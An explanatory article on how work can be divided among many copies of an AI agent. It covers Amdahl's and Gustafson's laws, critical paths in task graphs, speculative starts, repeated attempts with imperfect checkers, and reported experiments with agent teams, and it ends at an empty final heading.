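# Which kinds of work many copies of an AI agent can share, and which are limited by coordination or serial time

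## What it means to divide work among copies of an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop: it reasons about a goal, uses a tool such as a web search or a command line, reads the result and continues. Training the model is slow and expensive, but it produces a file of numbers, called the weights, and whoever has the file can load it on as many machines as they can pay for. Agents that run the same trained model at the same time are copies of one another, and a set of agents working towards one goal is a team.

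Teams range from a few agents to thousands. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of a commercial programming tool, suggests three to five agents for most jobs. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of roughly 10,000 concurrent agents settled a question about the equations of fluid flow about 88 hours after the first agents started. The question had been open for about 90 years.

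Ten thousand copies of an agent generally don't do ten thousand times as much work as one, because the gain depends on how much of the work can be done at the same time. Copies can translate a thousand letters simultaneously, but a long calculation in which every line uses the line above it has to be done in order.

### What copies share

Everything the model learned in training is in the weights, so every copy starts with the same skills. The copies differ in their context, the text that an agent can take into account at one time: its instructions, the messages it has received, the files it has opened, and its own reasoning so far. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) write an agent's behavior as π(aₜ | θ, cₜ), the probability that it takes action a at step t, given the weights θ and its context c at that step. Their system has a lead agent, which they call the CEO, and up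 to eight specialists, and θ is identical for all of them. A "Quantitative Analyst" and a "Data Engineer" on such a team are the same model, but they have different job descriptions and have read different material since they joined.

Anthropic describes what a new copy receives in its programming tool, Claude Code. The lead agent (the one that divides the task and collects the results) writes a message describing the piece of work. The copy normally gets that message, its own role instructions, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not get the lead's conversation with the user or the files the lead has already read. If the lead has spent an hour establishing that a bug is not in the database but leaves that out of the message, a copy sent to find the bug may well start with the database, even though it is as good a debugger as the lead. The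 exception is what Anthropic calls a fork, a copy that inherits the whole conversation up to that point. The two contexts still diverge from the next step on, and only the fork's final result comes back to the lead.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer engineers have dealt with this arrangement for decades. A distributed system also consists of machines with private memories that exchange information only through messages, and it has the same problems. One machine acts on outdated information, or overwrites what another has just done.

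A team of AI copies has several advantages over a team of people. In the speculative essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observes that firms struggle to hire and train good people. He argues that an AI firm could duplicate its best engineer with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", or duplicate a whole team that had worked well together and set it on a thousand projects at once. He gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how such firms will work. A developer can also upgrade a team of copies by moving it to a better model, which nobody can do with a department of mathematicians. OpenAI did this with its agents when a further-trained version of its model became available partway through the Navier–Stokes effort.

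In other ways, comparing copies to human employees overstates what the copies know. A human employee remembers years at the firm and has some sense of what the work is for. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* that many instances of a model exist only briefly, to do one subtask, without knowing how it fits into the whole. What a copy learns while working stays in its context, because its weights don't change as it works. A discovery therefore reaches the other copies only if some agent writes it down and the others use tokens to read it.

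Patel expects future systems to do better, with copies merging what they have learned and exchanging internal representations directly, so that there is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". The teams that Anthropic and Zarov and colleagues describe still rely on written messages and shared files. In the *Avalon-M1* system, any agent can also open a teammate's full record of its work, which people in an office cannot do. But these records are long, and an agent that read all of them would have little room left for its own task.

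### Sooner, more, or harder

People who call a team of agents "better" than one agent may mean different things. The team may finish the same job sooner. For example, ten agents might check a long manual for errors by lunchtime, when one would have needed until next week. The team may finish more separate jobs, with one agent for every customer complaint, though each complaint still takes as long to handle. Or it may solve a problem that one agent would not have solved at all.

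A team can deliver one of these without the others. For example, handling a thousand complaints at once doesn't speed up a single complaint that takes all day. Separate jobs are also the easy case, because no agent needs anything from another. The number of finished jobs can grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, as long as there are enough jobs and computers.

The ability to solve harder problems is a less distinct benefit, because it is partly a matter of speed. A lone agent that would need fifty years to solve a problem effectively cannot solve it for anyone with a deadline. Speed is probably not the only benefit, because a single context can hold only a limited amount of information. In a June 2025 account of its own research system, Anthropic wrote that such teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem, and that separate contexts add capacity for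 reasoning in parallel. But a single agent also uses more tokens when it runs for longer, so a team's success on a hard problem does not by itself show how much came from having several agents and how much from the extra effort.

### Elapsed time and total work

Elapsed time is the time from the start of a job to its end, regardless of how many agents work on it. Total work is the combined effort of all the agents, measured in agent-hours or tokens. If two agents work in parallel for three hours, the elapsed time is three hours and the total work is six agent-hours.

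To account for waiting, Zarov and colleagues give each agent its own clock, which advances when the agent reads, writes or runs a tool and stops while it waits. When an agent receives a message, its clock jumps forward to the time on the sender's clock when the message was sent, if that was later. The elapsed time for the whole job is the latest time on any agent's clock when the work ends. Suppose agent A works for two hours and sends its result to agent B, which has done one hour of other work and is waiting. B's clock jumps from one hour to two, and B works for another hour. The job takes three hours of elapsed time and four agent-hours of work.

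The two quantities can differ by a huge factor. The Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours of elapsed time and produced about 130 billion tokens, by OpenAI's count. At 50 tokens per second, the rate that Zarov and colleagues assume for their own much smaller model, one agent would need about 82 years to write that much. That figure doesn't estimate how long a lone agent would have taken to find the proof, because a lone agent would not have written the team's 2.7 million messages and might never have found the proof.

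Dividing a job among copies of an agent can shorten the elapsed time, but it seldom reduces the total work. It usually adds to it, because every copy has to read its instructions and understand the task before it does anything useful. The same team may therefore be worth running for a customer who is in a hurry but not for one who pays by the token.

### Amdahl's law

The standard limit on how much elapsed time a team can save comes from Gene Amdahl, an IBM computer designer who in 1967 was defending the single fast processor against proposals to join many processors together. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he estimated that 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", or data management, which had to happen in sequence. Special-purpose machines might cut that share to a half, but hardly to a third.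 Between 13% and 20% of the work would still be sequential, so no number of extra processors could raise throughput by more than about five to seven times.

Amdahl gave no formula, but later writers condensed the argument into one. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of the job that nobody can divide, and let n be the number of agents. If one agent needs one unit of time for the job, the serial part still takes s, and the remaining 1 − s shrinks to (1 − s)/n. The speedup is the elapsed time with one agent divided by the elapsed time with n:

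speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be split among agents, the serial fraction s is 0.1. Ten agents would need 10 hours for the serial part and 9 hours for the rest.

| Agents | Elapsed time (hours) | Speedup | Share of the agents' time spent working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 55 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 53% |
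| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 | 1% |

No team, however large, can finish in less than 10 hours, because 10 hours of the work can't be divided. The first nine extra agents save 81 hours, the next ninety save about 8, and the nine hundred after that save 49 minutes. By then, shortening the serial part helps far more than adding agents. If five of the ten serial hours could be divided, 100 agents would finish in just under six hours. Amdahl drew much the same conclusion, that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. A model that writes faster shortens every part of the job, including the serial part, which extra agents can't shorten.

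The last column of the table implies that a team of 100 people would be paid while idle for 91% of the time. Idle copies cost much less. In the system of Zarov and colleagues, an agent waiting for a message uses no computing time on the processors that run the model. If dividing the job added no work, 100 agents would do the same 100 hours of total work as one agent and finish earlier. The low percentages are therefore not in themselves an argument against a large team of copies, as they would be against a large team of people.

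The serial fraction depends on the plan as well as the task. If a programmer first settles how the parts of a program will connect, different workers can write those parts at the same time instead of waiting for one another. Small changes in the serial fraction matter a great deal for large teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that a job that is 95% divisible can be sped up by a factor of at most 20, and a job that is 50% divisible by a factor of at most 2.

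### Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law treats the job as fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writing from Sandia National Laboratories about a machine with 1,024 processors, objected that hardly anybody outside academic research takes a job of fixed size and runs it on more and more processors. Give people a more powerful computer and they run a finer simulation, then wait about as long as they did before. So Gustafson held the elapsed time constant and let the job grow. If s′ is the share of that elapsed time that goes to serial steps, the speedup over a single processor doing the same enlarged job is

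scaled speedup = n + (1 − n)s′

If the serial steps from the example still take ten hours, but ten agents work for the full 100 hours on a larger job, each agent has 90 hours for the divisible part. Together they complete 10 + 10 × 90 = 910 hours' worth of work, a speedup of 9.1. A hundred agents complete 9,010 hours' worth. The serial steps' share of the total work falls from 10% with one agent to 1.1% with ten and 0.1% with a hundred.

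The two formulas are consistent. With ten agents and the enlarged job's serial fraction of 10/910, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 9.1. The disagreement is about what people do with extra workers, and Gustafson is surely right that they often take on more work.

Whether this helps a team of agents depends on whether the serial part stays the same size as the job grows, and on whether the larger job is worth doing. Gustafson found that the serial part stayed about the same size because it consisted of things like loading the program. In a team of agents, it often includes a lead agent reading everyone's results, which takes longer when there are more results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the serial fraction as the part of a task that needs fresh human thought, and applies Gustafson's point to routine problems, because agents can do more of them in the same time. If someone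 needs one particular theorem, 910 hours of work on other theorems is of little use to them.

### Dependent steps, coordination cost and duplicated effort

Both formulas describe a best case, in which dividing the work takes no time or effort and no two agents do the same thing. Real teams fall short of this for reasons familiar from everyday life.

Some steps depend on others. Plaster has to dry before anyone can paint it, and adding a second painter does not make it dry faster. Amdahl's serial fraction combines all such waiting into one number, while a diagram of the dependencies also shows the critical path, which is the slowest chain of dependent steps. Claude Code's teams keep a simple version of this diagram in their shared task list, where no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete.

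Copies of an agent spend time and tokens dividing the work, informing one another, waiting and sorting out conflicts. Coordination can take longer than the task itself, just as six friends planning a weekend away can spend longer agreeing on a date than one of them would have needed to book the whole trip. Anthropic also warns that when many copies return detailed results, the results can use up much of the lead agent's context.

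Agents can also duplicate each other's work. Claude Code guards against the simplest form of this, two agents doing the same task, by locking a task when an agent claims it. Two agents with different tasks can still pursue the same idea. Because copies have had identical training, they are more likely to do this than people with different educations.

Reducing one of these limits can worsen another. The flatmates could avoid the second carton by texting before every trip to the shop, but they would then spend a lot of time texting. Zarov and colleagues, who extend Amdahl's formula with terms for communication, wasted parallel work and delay, conclude that coordination is worthwhile only while the efficiency it gains outweighs the working time it takes up. Anthropic advises its customers against forming such a team for sequential tasks, edits to a single file and work with many dependencies.

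## Steps that must wait for earlier steps

A task graph can be used to measure how sequential a job is, which makes it easier to apply Anthropic's advice against using teams for sequential tasks. It is a diagram with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that needs its result. Suppose a company wants a recommendation between two suppliers. The table lists the steps, and its last column gives the arrows.

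| Step | Hours | Needs the result of |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the first supplier's contract | 2 | nothing |
| 2. Read the second supplier's contract | 3 | nothing |
| 3. Check both suppliers' accounts | 2 | nothing |
| 4. Compare the contracts | 1 | steps 1 and 2 |
| 5. Write the recommendation | 1 | steps 3 and 4 |

The total work, W, is 9 hours. The critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest, runs through steps 2, 4 and 5, and its length, C, is 5 hours. In a large graph, a program can find C by working forwards through the steps and calculating the earliest time each can finish. That time is the step's own length plus the latest finishing time among the steps it needs, and C is the latest finishing time in the graph.

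### Limits on elapsed time

In one hour, n agents can do at most n agent-hours of work, so the job takes at least W/n hours. The steps on the critical path have to run one after another, so it also takes at least C hours. Therefore:

elapsed time ≥ the larger of W/n and C

Two agents can finish the supplier job in 5 hours, and a third wouldn't make it any faster.

There is also a limit in the other direction, as long as whoever hands out the steps follows one rule. A step is ready when everything it needs is finished, and no ready step may wait while an agent is idle. Then:

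elapsed time ≤ W/n + C

To see why, consider first the time when all n agents are working. It can't exceed W/n hours, because by then they would have done all the work. The rest of the time, at least one agent is idle, so by the rule some agent is already working on every ready step. The longest chain of unfinished steps always begins with a ready step, so it keeps getting shorter whenever an agent is idle. It was C hours long at the start, so the time with an idle agent can't exceed C hours.

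For example, take a job of 60 one-hour steps whose longest chain has 12 steps.

| Agents | At least (hours) | At most (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 42 |
| 5 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 20 | 12 | 15 |
| 60 | 12 | 13 |

Suppose a job has 60 steps that each take one agent an hour. Twelve of them form a chain, in which each step must wait for the one before it, and the other 48 are independent. One agent would need 60 hours, and no team can finish in less than the 12 hours the chain takes, so a team can be at most five times as fast as one agent. Five agents can reach that limit if one starts on the chain at once while the other four do the independent steps. If all five begin with the independent steps, nobody starts the chain until the tenth hour, and the job takes 21 hours.

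In other graphs, reordering the steps doesn't help. If the first 11 steps form a chain and the remaining 49 all need the eleventh, five agents need at least 21 hours, and finishing in 12 hours takes 49 agents. Looking at the graph first therefore helps in choosing a team size. Marcus' *Optimal Agent Scheduling System*, the documentation of a tool for managing agents, describes software that finds the longest chain and the tasks that can run simultaneously, then recommends a number of agents.

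Amdahl's formula can overestimate how long such jobs take. With the chain as the serial part, it predicts that five agents need 12 + 48/5 = 21.6 hours, although they can finish in 12 if their tasks are well ordered. The formula assumes that all other work stops while the serial part runs, but in a task graph, other agents can often work during that time.

### An experiment with programming teams

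Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much real teams gain from jobs with different graphs. They gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming tasks at a time. Each task was to write one Python function in its own file, using a specification and tests the researchers had already written. The functions made up a mathematical library, a program for analyzing sales data or a program for drawing images. All agents on a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The researchers ran each combination five times.

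They also varied the dependencies. In the mathematical library, for example, the function for the variance needs the one for the mean, which needs the one that adds up a list. The longest chain had 2 tasks in the highly parallel version, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version, and all the other tasks were independent. If every task takes equally long, five agents face these limits:

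| Version | Longest chain | Speedup by Amdahl's formula | Highest speedup the graph allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The researchers used Amdahl's formula as their upper bound. The last column shows that a team could in principle exceed it.

In the first experiment, a program assigned the tasks in advance and gave each dependency chain to a single agent. Teams gained most on the highly parallel version, less on the mixed one and almost nothing on the highly serial one. Even on the highly parallel version, the typical speedup was 2.19, significantly below Amdahl's bound. The shortfall came mainly from the GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams, and the Claude teams didn't fall significantly short.

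On the highly serial version, teams were on average 1.13 times as fast as one agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens. Some of these tokens were chatter. In one run on the mixed version, a Gemini agent kept announcing that it was idle and congratulating its teammate. In that run, 45% of the replies achieved nothing.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks. The median speedup across all versions fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and attempted tasks before the earlier ones were ready. In one run, all three agents claimed the same number-formatting function, and one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

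Agents that chose their own tasks coped better with a slow teammate, because others could pick up its unfinished work. The slowest agent in a round typically kept the rest waiting 1.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when the program assigned the tasks.

These delays of a few seconds mattered because the tasks were small. A message or a false start adds a lot to the time needed to write one short function but would add proportionally less to a day's work, so the slowdown may not carry over to bigger steps. However, the results make teams that organized themselves look better than they were, because failed runs were left out. Those teams ran out of time so often that the researchers had to repeat runs 91 times, while teams with assigned tasks never ran out of time.

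*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 configurations and on six sets of test tasks. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite it as evidence that teams tend to do better than single agents on work that divides easily but can do worse on sequential work.

### Graphs that grow during the work

Programmers can often draw the task graph before work starts, but researchers usually can't, because each result suggests the next experiments. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research of this kind as a search for a good recipe, meaning the methods and settings, for training an AI model. The search starts with a baseline recipe. Each later step tries a variant of an earlier recipe, and finishing a step makes more variants available.

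A typical simulated graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and the layers are widest a little over a quarter of the way down. Each new step builds on a parent from the layer above, and parents that improved more on their own predecessors tend to have more variants. One extra unit of improvement gives a parent about four times as many. Nearly half the steps also merge in changes from additional recipes.

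A step's score is its best parent's score plus a random change. Near the start, about five in six variants beat their parent, but only about one in three does in the deepest layer. Steps also take longer as the layers get deeper, from one unit of time for the baseline to ten in the deepest layer.

Chai fitted the branching and merging to two real searches by AI systems, one for ways to train language models and one for ways to train image generators. The simulated graphs resemble the real ones in how many parents the steps have and how unevenly variants are spread among parents. In the language-model search, the best recipe lay 94% of the way down the graph, as it did in simulated graphs of the same size. In the image search, the figure was 92% for the real graph and 88% for simulated ones. Two searches are a small sample, and other kinds of research may branch differently.

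Chai measures progress by coverage, which is the share of all steps the team has finished, and by the best score among those finished steps. Every finished step adds to coverage, but it raises the best score only if it scores higher than all earlier ones.

We can estimate from the simulation's rules how much extra agents could help. A chain through all 17 layers takes about 94 units of time, and the total work is roughly 3,000 units, so no team could finish a typical graph more than about 30 times as fast as one agent. With unlimited agents, about half of all steps would be finished in the first 15% of the shortest possible time, because the widest layers come early. The best score would also rise quickly at first, since most early variants are improvements. But the best recipe would typically appear only after almost 90% of the shortest possible time, because so many other recipes have to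 come before it.

### Real dependencies and habits of ordering

Records of past work can make it look more sequential than it had to be. Suppose an agent improves a training recipe by cleaning the data and then by changing the model's design. The record shows the second experiment building on the first. But a second agent could have tested the new design on the baseline at the same time, leaving only a final run to check that the two changes work together. Many of the arrows in Chai's real graphs may connect steps like these, in which case a larger team could go faster than the graphs suggest.

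One can test whether a dependency is real by asking whether a different earlier result would change how the later step is done. Often the later step needs only a small part of that result. In the programming experiment, the software blocked agents from claiming a task until the team had marked the tasks before it as complete. Yet the specifications already described what each function would return, so an agent could have written the variance function before anyone had finished the mean, and waited only to run it. In one run, a Claude agent reported for 13 consecutive rounds that it was still blocked on task 5, although the team already had working code for tasks 6 to 16.

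Sometimes a different method avoids a long chain of dependent steps. Adding up a million numbers with a running total takes 999,999 additions, each of which needs the result of the one before. Many workers could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. They would do the same number of additions in only 20 rounds.

### Computations with no known short route

Some calculations, such as the circuit value problem, seem to have no such trick. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which outputs a yes or a no depending on its inputs. The problem is to work out the circuit's final output from its inputs. The obvious method is to evaluate the gates in order, since a gate's output isn't known until its inputs are. If the circuit is one long chain of gates, this method leaves nothing for a second worker to do.

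Computer scientists study this using two classes of problems, P and NC. P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve together much faster, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. The number of processors must also grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Adding up a list of numbers, for example, is in NC. Every problem in NC is also in P, but no one knows whether the two classes are the same.

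Computer scientists have proved that any problem in P can be quickly translated into a circuit value problem, so a fast parallel method for circuit value problems would give one for everything in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete, and many are known. Most experts believe that none of them has a fast parallel method, which would mean that NC and P are different, but no one has proved it.

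*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) adopts this belief as an assumption. Its introduction is less careful and says that complexity theory "proves some problems parallelize efficiently, while others do not". When the paper was written, researchers had proved only the first half of that claim for problems in P.

They go further and propose that physical simulation, decision-making over many steps and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial, so progress on them requires more sequential steps as well as more parallel computing. They prove that inherently serial decision-making problems exist, given the assumption about P. For mathematics, they argue by analogy that the solution to a school word problem is like a circuit, because it is a small network of calculations that feed into one another.

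In some experiments, a language model answered mathematics questions better by reasoning for longer than by taking a majority vote among shorter attempts that used the same number of tokens in total. This is limited evidence about teams, because each attempt covered the whole question rather than a part of it.

Even if the hypothesis is true, a team may still be very useful. The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most cases in practice could be easier, or that a parallel method might give a good enough approximate answer. They also exclude problems that are hard because there are so many possibilities to search.

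More than one worker can sometimes help with an "inherently serial" problem. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step, with each cell's next state depending on its own current state and its neighbors'. Working out one cell's state after 1,000 steps can take about a million small calculations, and the longest chain that must be done in order has 1,000. Up to 1,000 workers could therefore usefully share the job, because all the cells in a row can change at once, but they would still have to go through the steps in order.

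### Starting early on a guess

An agent can also start a step early by guessing the result that the step depends on. Suppose one agent is running a four-hour test of a new training method, and if the test succeeds, a larger experiment will need three hours of preparation. An idle agent could start preparing immediately. If the test succeeds, the whole job takes four hours instead of seven. If it fails, the team has wasted three agent-hours but lost no time.

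In general, if the first step takes a hours, the second takes b hours, and the guess is right with probability p, then:

expected time saved = p × the smaller of a and b

If a guess has a 90% chance of being right, starting early saves 2.7 hours on average and wastes an average of 0.3 agent-hours. Even an unlikely guess saves some time on average if the agent would otherwise be idle and the team can easily discard the work. Guessing makes more sense for copies of an agent than for people, because discarded work wastes only tokens. But if all agents are busy, guessing takes one away from a step that the job certainly needs. And if nobody notices that a guess was wrong, the error can spread to everything built on it.

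Mathematicians guess in this way when they use a lemma, a smaller result needed for a theorem, before anyone has proved it. Companies have begun to measure how well AI models make such guesses. SwarmBench, a benchmark by Acyclic Labs, tests whether a model can anticipate upcoming work and start other agents on it early, according to an entry in a software directory (TrustList, *SwarmBench by Acyclic Labs*, 2026). Acyclic Labs found that models often coordinated so badly that a team could do worse than one agent.

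Guessing works much less well for long chains. If each result in a 12-step chain is 90% predictable, the chance of correctly guessing all 11 results that the last step depends on is only 31%. A team could instead prepare for every possibility. For a single yes-or-no result, this takes two agents, one for each answer, and is certain to save time. But to start the twelfth step immediately after 11 such results, the team would need 2,048 agents, and each further result would double that number. Liu and colleagues point out that the resources needed to guess a whole sequence of steps and check it in parallel also grow exponentially.

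## Independent searches and repeated attempts

Some jobs have no chain of dependent steps. A company that wants 5,000 customer reviews translated can give each review to a different copy with the same instructions, and no copy needs to know what the others have written. The critical path is then the slowest translation.

### What makes pieces independent

Work divides this easily if each copy can start from its own part of the input and write its result where no other copy is writing. Combining the results must also take little effort compared with producing them, and a mistake must spoil only the piece it occurs in. The reviews meet all these conditions. The chapters of a novel don't quite, because someone has to reconcile the translations afterwards so that names and tone match throughout. Ranking the 5,000 reviews by how angry the customers are is also harder to divide. Each copy can score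 its own review, but the ranking is useless unless all the copies use the scale the same way.

Even when the pieces are independent, the job isn't finished until the slowest piece is. Suppose 100 copies take one item each, and an item usually takes one hour but one in twenty takes five. The average item takes 1.2 hours, but the chance that all 100 take one hour is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. So the job almost always takes five hours, and most copies are idle for four of them.

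By the limits in the previous section, twenty copies that each took a new item whenever they finished one would typically need between 6 and 11 hours. The other eighty copies therefore save between one and six hours. Starting the slow items first or splitting them up helps, if anyone can tell in advance which they are. If an item is slow only by chance, for example because a website doesn't respond, a second copy can start it again and the team can use whichever result comes first.

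### Anthropic's research feature

Searching for information often nearly meets these conditions. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a feature where a lead agent plans the research and typically starts three to five other agents at once. Each researches a different aspect of the question and returns a condensed result, and the lead agent decides whether to search further. In one test, the task was to identify the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed to find the answer, but a team of agents found it by dividing the question into separate tasks.

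On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40 would become about 76. Running searches in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

However, the team used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a single agent with four times the tokens might have closed much of the gap.

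*SwarmBench* (2026), a paper on language models as managers of teams, compares a team with a single agent whose budget equals the team's average spending. The single agent kept revising its answer until the money ran out. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the single agent and the team's lead, the team still did better on three of four tasks. Extra effort therefore doesn't seem to fully explain the team's advantage, although repeatedly revising one answer may be a poor way for a lone agent to use the money.

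The lead agent also has to divide the question well. When Anthropic's lead agent gave vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others investigated the supply chains of 2025. Early versions sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question. Anthropic then added rules to the instructions that called for one agent to find a simple fact, two to four for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The lead agent had to wait for every agent in a group to finish before continuing, so one slow search could hold up the whole system.

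Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for work with many dependencies or work in which all agents need the same context. It wrote that most coding tasks contain fewer independent pieces than research does. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) still said that single agents handle most business workflows effectively.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

When a problem can't be split, a team can give the whole problem to every copy and hope that one of them solves it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

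chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Ten attempts would give a 40% chance, and adding another 50 to the first 50 would raise it from 92% to 99.4%. The attempts can all run at the same time, so the elapsed time is at most that of the slowest one.

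The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that it depends almost entirely on assuming that the attempts are independent and that someone can always pick out a success. Copies of one model often make the same choices, so their attempts can fail together.

The formula also overestimates the success rate if p is an average over problems of different difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at half the problems in a set and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, as before. But with 50 attempts per problem, it will solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, which is about 50% of the set rather than the 92% given by the formula.

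In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gave the right answer in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. Applied to that average, the formula predicts that ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of the problems. The model's success rates on the individual problems give a prediction of only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

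### Recognizing a success

In the example with 50 attempts, the team ends up with two or three right answers and about 47 wrong ones. If it can't tell which are right and picks one at random, it is right 5% of the time, which is no better than a single attempt. To benefit from the other 49 attempts, it needs a checker or another good way to choose.

Real checkers make mistakes, and Iyengar derives a formula for how much these matter. Let the checker accept a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and let the team submit one of the accepted answers at random. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, then:

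chance of submitting a right answer = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ), where s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts a given attempt. The first factor, τp / s, is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts at least one of the k attempts, and it approaches 1 as k grows. More attempts don't change the first factor, so the team's chance of success can't exceed it.

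The table shows the results for p = 0.05 and a checker that accepts every right answer.

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Success with 50 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% | 51% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

A checker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty cuts the team's success nearly in half, because there are so many bad answers to check. Harder problems need stricter checkers. If only one attempt in a thousand is right and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Repeated attempts at very hard problems are therefore most useful when a program can check answers almost without error, as a proof checker can for formal proofs.

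### How selection has changed since 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one fix that passed the tests for 56% of the bugs. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. But the benchmark supplied the tests used to check the fixes, and a programmer with a new bug may have no test that shows whether it is fixed.

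The tests were also imperfect. For 11.3% of the bugs, they gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same fix. In a set of competitive programming problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the set listed as correct. Repeated attempts didn't always help, either. Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

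Brown and colleagues found that, without an automatic checker to identify right answers, making more attempts at mathematics problems hardly improved the answers selected. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. The researchers tried choosing the most common answer and choosing with a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the best improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Choosing the most common answer fails when the model produces the right answer only rarely and a wrong answer more often.

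In early 2026, agents still had trouble choosing the best of their own attempts. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and the use of other tools. Making four attempts instead of one raised the chance that at least one was right by about half on average, but the agents often failed to pick the right one. Sometimes they did worse with more attempts to choose from. GPT-5, a stronger model than most of those tested, was generally a worse judge of the attempts than the models that had made them. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models find their own way of working easier to follow.

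Selection improved later in the year. An AI judge usually gives each attempt a single grade, which produced ties in about 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages 20 possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A slight preference for one attempt then affects the result even when both attempts would have received the same single grade. The judge compares attempts in pairs on whether the agent met the requirements, whether the output is as expected, and whether there are signs of unresolved errors. To reduce the number of comparisons, it compares most attempts only with a few that did well in a first round.

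With this method, GPT-5.5's score rose from 83.1% with one attempt to 86.5% when a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose among five attempts. A perfect judge would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA applied the same method to one of its own models, which judged its own attempts. Choosing from five attempts raised the model's score on a newer version of Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 71.9%. On 400 BrowseComp questions, choosing from three attempts raised its score from 71.5% to 79.8%, about 70% of the gain possible with a perfect judge. On three sets of software problems, the gains were only 1.1 to 2.4 points.

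Adding more judges does not reliably keep wrong answers from being accepted, because judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics questions were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes the accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened on the mathematics questions but not on a set of science questions.

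### Searching with and without communication

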